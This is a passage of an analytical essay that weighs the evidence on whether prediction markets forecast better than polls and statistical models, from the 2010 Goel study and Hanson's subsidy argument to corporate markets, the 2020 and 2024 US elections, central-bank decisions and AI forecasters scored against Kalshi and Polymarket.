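A market can also be useful because it reacts quickly. Goel and colleagues gave the example of the Iowa market's contract on Colin Powell winning the 1996 Republican nomination. Its price fell sharply within minutes of Powell scheduling a press conference, because traders guessed that he would withdraw. Pennock's slides have a similar case from the 2012 Republican primaries. Rick Santorum led the Ohio polls by a wide margin until Mitt Romney won Michigan. The Ohio market swung to Romney within hours, while Nate Silver's poll-based forecast took at least a couple of days longer.

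Chris Masse, who ran Midas Oracle, argued in 2009 that the real value of prediction markets was their speed and that any added accuracy was tiny. Goel and colleagues replied that most decisions can wait, and that a well-designed poll or model may be able to react almost as fast. The first point is plausible for a product launch. They gave no evidence for the second, and their study couldn't have provided any, because it compared forecasts made before an event and did not track how each method responded to news.

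### What a market costs, and who should pay

Goel and colleagues admitted that they had not compared the costs of markets, polls and models. This is a serious gap in an argument about whether markets are worth their cost, and the economist Robin Hanson's work is directly relevant to it. Goel and colleagues thanked Hanson for comments on the paper. He was also chief scientist at Consensus Point, a company that set up markets for firms. In 2012 Hanson published *Prediction Markets "Fail" To Mooch* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He was answering the economist Casey Mulligan and a review by Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, who had discussed why some markets attract too few traders to work. The post was not a reply to the 2010 study.

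Mulligan's explanation was that people are wary of trading with anyone who might know more than they do. A market therefore needs some participants who trade for another reason, such as the fun of betting on sport. Hanson replied that a market needs such participants only if the person who wants the forecast expects to get it free. A sponsor can instead subsidise the market, so that informed traders profit at the sponsor's expense. He saw a prediction market as a way to pay for information, and thought a thin market without a subsidy shows only that nobody paid. Markets on whether investigators would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, for example, had put the chance very high. Snowberg and colleagues said there had been no information for those markets to collect. Hanson thought the information existed, but that the people who had it would have wanted far more money than the markets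 offered.

Chen and Pennock describe how such a subsidy works in a design that Hanson invented. A computer program, the market maker, always offers to buy and sell, and the sponsor covers its losses. In the most common version, a trader who moves the probability of an event from r to p makes a profit of b × ln(p/r) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) if it doesn't. The sponsor chooses b. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, which is $6,931 if b is $10,000.

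Under these rules, a trader who knows that the true chance is 74% when the market puts it at 70% can expect to earn only $39 by correcting the error, which won't pay for much research. To make small corrections worthwhile, the sponsor has to raise b, which raises its maximum loss in proportion. Chen and Pennock call the choice of b "more art than science" in practice. The last bit of accuracy may therefore be expensive, and Hanson accepted that the people who want information may not be willing to pay what it costs. *Why prediction markets aren't popular*, an article in the magazine Works in Progress, goes further and argues that liquid markets on a wide range of important topics would need expensive subsidies.

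Other advocates think the cost can be very low. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, reports that Hypermind, a play-money market he runs, gives out $5,000 a year in prizes and has covered more than 1,000 questions since 2014. Writing the questions and maintaining the site add to the expense. But if a market can be this cheap, even a modest gain in accuracy might justify one. However, Servan-Schreiber says well-designed prediction polls can be cheap too, so low cost alone is no reason to prefer a market.

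The Las Vegas football market was about as far from thin as a researcher could find, and its lead over the win-loss model was still only 0.4 points, so Hanson's view doesn't account for the football result. His view matters more for questions that nobody bets on for fun, including most policy questions, because a sponsor would have to pay for the trading that football fans provide for free.

Hanson also objected to how contests compare markets with other methods, citing one run by *New Scientist*. Four teams tried to forecast the magazine's sales, including a market of about 25 staff members. Hanson saw the forecasts of four contestants, whose average errors ranged from 8.5% to 10.7% over 17 forecasts, with no statistically significant differences between them. On Overcoming Bias, he argued that the contest had treated the market as one more method, when it should be a forum where people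 decide how much weight to give each method. A fair test would let the traders see the other forecasts first. Las Vegas bettors already had something close to this, since anyone can look up a team's record. The football study can therefore be read as a test of how much a forum adds to one simple method. On that reading, the forum added the remaining third of the gain.

### "How much are you betting?"

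When someone claims to have found something better than a market, advocates of markets usually ask why that person isn't getting rich. A reader of the economics website Econlib (2008) called this the "old efficient market test". On Overcoming Bias the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked the statistician Andrew Gelman, who had written about Erikson and Wlezien's corrected polls, how much he was betting and how much the two political scientists had bet before they published. Gelman answered that betting seemed like too much trouble and that he preferred to spend his working time writing. He added that he had said only that markets "have been" inferior to the polls, and that he wouldn't be surprised if traders eventually fixed the problem.

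The challenge is partly fair to raise against corrected polls, even though the Iowa market has a low cap on stakes. It doesn't undermine the 2010 study, because Goel and colleagues never claimed that their simple models could beat the market. A gambler who relied on the win-loss model in Las Vegas should expect to lose money, but the model can still be accurate enough for someone who only wants a forecast.

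## What later comparisons found, 2011 to 2026

Most later studies report squared errors or Brier scores, in which a small percentage gap is about twice as large as it is in RMSE. The market's squared error in the 2010 study was 6% lower than the win-loss model's for football and 11% lower than the regression's for films.

### Inside companies

Goel and colleagues doubted that markets would improve many business decisions, but their data came from sport and films. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, analysed markets that Google, Ford and a basic-materials conglomerate ran for their employees. The published paper calls the conglomerate Firm X, but the 2013 working version names it as Koch Industries and gives the detailed figures used here.

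Several things could have made these markets inaccurate. They had far fewer traders than public exchanges, and employees might want their own projects to look good. The prizes were also small. Google spent $10,000 a quarter on them, Ford gave out several $100 gift certificates, and Koch publicised only the names of its best traders.

Ford employed an expert to forecast weekly sales, so the researchers could compare the market with an official forecast. Google and Koch had no such forecasts, but before trading began, someone with relevant knowledge had to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges or choose a threshold that the outcome had a 50% chance of exceeding. The threshold, or the middle of the ranges, serves as a rough expert forecast.

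| Market | Rival forecast | Market's squared error | Market's RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly vehicle sales | Official sales forecast | 26% lower | 14% lower |
| Google, demand for products | Expert's ranges | 27% lower | 15% lower |
| Koch, economic figures | Expert's ranges | 8% lower | 4% lower |
| Koch, economic figures | Expert's threshold | 9% lower | 5% lower |

The Ford comparison is probably the fairest. The company planned production around the official forecast, most traders had no access to it, and the market price was taken just before the expert issued the forecast. But there were only 78 observations, from six vehicle lines over 13 weeks, and the p-value was 0.104, so the gap in accuracy could be due to chance. At Google and Koch, traders could start from the experts' ranges and improve on them, and the experts may have put less effort into those ranges than Ford's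 forecaster put into the sales forecast.

The Ford and Google results are the best evidence against the claim that markets add little, at least when the alternative is a company expert. They don't show that the markets would have beaten a simple statistical model by as much, because Cowgill and Zitzewitz didn't test one. A regression on recent sales might have achieved much of the market's improvement over the expert at Ford. The expert's forecast was still useful, too. When the researchers used both forecasts to predict Ford's sales, the best-fitting combination gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the expert 0.38.

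Some of the markets did affect decisions. Ford said in 2011 that it had decided against a branded bike carrier and an in-car vacuum because of trading in another market, which forecast how focus groups would react to new features. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four cases at different companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. They concluded that accuracy was already good enough and that the main obstacle was that managers might not want the information to spread. Goel and colleagues had not considered this drawback.

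### Prediction polls with better arithmetic

The football polls of 2010 had two weaknesses as a test of polling: fans chose to take part, and they could look up the betting line. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, addressed the first by randomly assigning people to markets or polls. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, report results for more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons. The project ranked traders by their earnings and poll forecasters by their Brier scores. Some poll forecasters worked alone and others in teams, which had up to 15 members according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

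In both seasons, the market was more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, and then adjusted the result for excessive caution. The polls' lead was largest at the start of long-running questions. Servan-Schreiber, who runs a prediction market himself, co-wrote the study, so it wasn't only the work of market sceptics.

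Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, measured how much each step contributed in a later season. They cite the 2010 study as perhaps the closest earlier work, but object that its polls and markets had different participants. Their data came from 535 people whom the project had assigned to a market. Each trader had to state the probability of the event before placing an order. The market covered 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal, and questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

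The researchers combined the stated beliefs as follows:

1. They kept only the most recent 20% of the statements on a question.
2. They gave each trader a weight between 0.1 and 1 according to past accuracy, and raised it to the fourth power. A weight of 0.5 becomes about 0.06, so the best forecasters dominate.
3. They extremised the average, which means moving it away from 50%, with the formula p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). This turns 70% into 84%.

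Extremising helps because random error tends to pull people's answers towards the middle, and because each person knows only part of the evidence. If several people separately reach 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all those reasons would usually be more confident than 70%. The researchers chose the settings using earlier seasons, so they didn't tune the method to the outcomes they tested it on.

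Dana and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the table shows their figures divided by two to match the usual scale.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Most recent 20% only | 0.125 |
| Also weighted by track record | 0.109 |
| Also extremised | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the price and the extremised beliefs | 0.105 |

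The market's squared error was 20% lower than the plain average's, whereas in the 2010 football data the market led by only 1% or 2%. More than half of the gap came from stale answers, which matter much less when a poll closes on the day of the game. The track-record weights then removed the rest of the market's lead. The final poll's error was 7.5% lower than the market's (the paper's text says 12%, which doesn't match its own scores). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

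This supports the 2010 claim only for well-designed polls. A firm that simply averaged its employees' guesses about slow-moving events would lose a fair amount of accuracy. To avoid this, it would need to ask them repeatedly and score their forecasts. Dana and colleagues' poll relied on a market, because the traders could see the latest price and the best offers when they stated their beliefs. Atanasov and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence that a poll can replace a market.

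The last row of the table is more of a problem for the efficient-market argument. If prices already contained everything the traders knew, adding their stated beliefs shouldn't have helped. Yet the average of the two was better than the price on 85% of questions, with a p-value of 0.004. Part of this is arithmetic. For any two forecasts,

Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − ¼ × (mean squared difference between the forecasts)

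Combining two forecasts of similar accuracy gives a more accurate forecast than either alone, provided they disagree enough. The beliefs and prices met both conditions, even though the same people had produced both. However, the project paid participants a flat $250 in gift cards for trading on at least 25 questions. With more money at stake, traders might have put more of their information into the price.

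### The 2020 election

The same arithmetic explains the main result of *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2021). The paper compared *The Economist*'s statistical model, which used polls and economic conditions, with prices on PredictIt, a US exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract. The data covered 13 battleground states on each of the 216 days before the 2020 presidential election. The model had a Brier score of 0.1523, the market 0.1539, and a plain average of the two 0.1499.

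The model's lead over the market was only 1%. The market was clearly better in April, and the model was better from September. The model was too confident of Democratic wins in Florida and North Carolina, while the market was too uncertain about Minnesota and New Hampshire. On the day before the election, the two forecasts typically differed by about 24 percentage points, and their average scored 0.123 (lower is better), against 0.134 for the model and 0.141 for the market.

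The result supports Goel and colleagues, though *The Economist*'s model was far from simple. It also depends heavily on Wisconsin, where the model gave Joe Biden a 97% chance and the market gave him 68%. He won the state by fewer than 21,000 votes. If he had lost it, the model's final score would have risen to 0.206 and the market's to only 0.169. The market would then also have beaten the average, which would have scored 0.173. Sethi and colleagues found that a trader who followed the model would have made a 16% profit overall, but would have lost money if Biden had lost Wisconsin and either Georgia or Arizona.

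More than 2,800 forecasts from each method may sound like plenty of data, but they concern 13 results, and those results move together. If polls underestimate a candidate in Michigan, they probably do so in Wisconsin as well. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that n equally correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two errors. If it were 0.5, the 13 states would be equivalent to 13/7, or about 1.9, independent observations. A study of one election therefore has close to one independent observation, however many states and days it includes.

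### The 2024 election

In October 2024, a month before the vote, US regulation first allowed the exchange Kalshi to list election contracts. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored its prices over that month against other markets and three well-known poll-based models. Kalshi supplied the trading data. These are some of the average daily Brier scores:

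| Forecast | National | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | – |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| *The Economist* | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

Every market beat every model in the national race. Kalshi's squared error was 23% lower than Silver Bulletin's, the best of the models. This is weak evidence against the 2010 claim because the national scores all depend on one result. Polymarket gave Donald Trump an average chance of 59.5%, and the models gave him 50% or 51%. If Kamala Harris had won, Polymarket's squared error would have been about 0.36 and the models' about 0.25.

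Trump's win was only about 1.2 times as likely under Polymarket's forecast as under a 50% forecast. Someone who considered the two forecasts equally credible before the election should therefore have been about 54% confident in Polymarket's afterward. The battleground states add little evidence, because Trump won all seven.

The congressional races are more informative, since both parties won some of them. In the Senate races, Kalshi's error was 4% lower than FiveThirtyEight's and 17% lower than *The Economist*'s. In the House districts, FiveThirtyEight's error was 20% lower than Kalshi's. The House contracts opened six days before the election and attracted $236,000 between them, compared with $10.1 million for the Senate races. If markets are a way to pay for information, as Hanson sees them, we would expect them to do worse where they attract less money, though six days of trading are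 too few to rule out bad luck.

In two other studies of the same election, the verdict on prediction markets depended on what they were compared with. Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues (2025), in *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?*, judged Polymarket superior to polling, especially in swing states, but they used raw polls, a comparison Erikson and Wlezien had rejected. Saiegh, in *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, found that options on the S&P 500 share index gave a better forecast than polls or prediction markets, and that prediction markets tended to overestimate Trump's chances, though one election can't settle whether 60% was too high.

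Clinton and Huang (2025) were much more critical in *Prediction Markets?*. They examined more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. Crane and Strumpf ranked the three in the opposite order for the national race.

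The results most likely differ because Crane and Strumpf scored the forecasts on the same contests, while Clinton and Huang's percentages cover all the political markets active on each exchange. An exchange that lists harder questions, such as the exact margin of victory, will get a lower percentage even if its prices are just as good. The percentages also don't show whether a poll or model would have done better on those questions, so they don't test the 2010 claim.

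In the DL News article *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, a Kalshi spokesman said that calibration was the true measure of accuracy and that Kalshi's was almost perfect. But calibration alone can't establish accuracy, as the New York rain example shows. Clinton replied that accuracy wasn't really the point of the paper. He was more concerned that exchanges priced the same contract differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. According to DL News, 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets tended to reverse a day's price change the next day.

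This is good evidence against market efficiency, but such mispricing may reduce accuracy only slightly. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 percentage points above Kalshi's. If one exchange had the correct probability and the other was off by 2.4 points, the second exchange's expected Brier score would be only 0.0006 higher.

### Economists, central banks and AI forecasters

Economic data arrive every month, so they offer more independent tests than elections do. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi with the Bloomberg consensus, which combines economists' forecasts. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) reports that the two performed similarly on core inflation and unemployment, while Kalshi did better on headline inflation, which includes food and energy. The market matched the survey on some questions and beat it on others,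 which is close to the 2010 finding.

Kalshi also had a perfect record on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions on the day before each meeting, better than the futures contracts that investors normally use. But this is little evidence about how markets compare with polls, because futures prices also come from a market and there is often not much left to predict a day before the meeting.

Over longer periods, a poll may do better. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, by Karvetski, compared Polymarket with the professional forecasters at Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Across 25 meetings of four central banks, the average Brier score was 0.102 for the forecasters and 0.126 for Polymarket, so the poll's error was 19% lower. The 2010 study, by contrast, never found a poll ahead of the market in its own data. Karvetski works for Good Judgment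 and the sample is small, but the test used every day on which both forecasts were available. The forecasters are also a selected group, much harder to replace than 100 people on Mechanical Turk.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) scored 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models against prices on Kalshi and Polymarket at the time of each forecast. Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm. Among five of the leading forecasters, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the market by 0.0076 on a Brier-type score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.0039 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.0033. Two versions of the older GPT-5.5 trailed the market by about 0.006. These margins are small, which fits the 2010 pattern, although selecting the top performers from 18 models probably overstates their accuracy slightly.

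Gu and colleagues also found a flaw in the "how much are you betting?" challenge. One version of GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market but earned a 17% return in a simulation that ignored the effect of its trades on prices. For example, suppose a contract costs 50 cents, the true probability is 60% and the forecaster says 90%. The forecast is off by 30 points and the price by only 10, yet the forecaster buys and gains 10 cents per contract on average. An accurate forecaster can also lose money by betting the wrong amounts, so trading profits are a poor measure of forecast accuracy.
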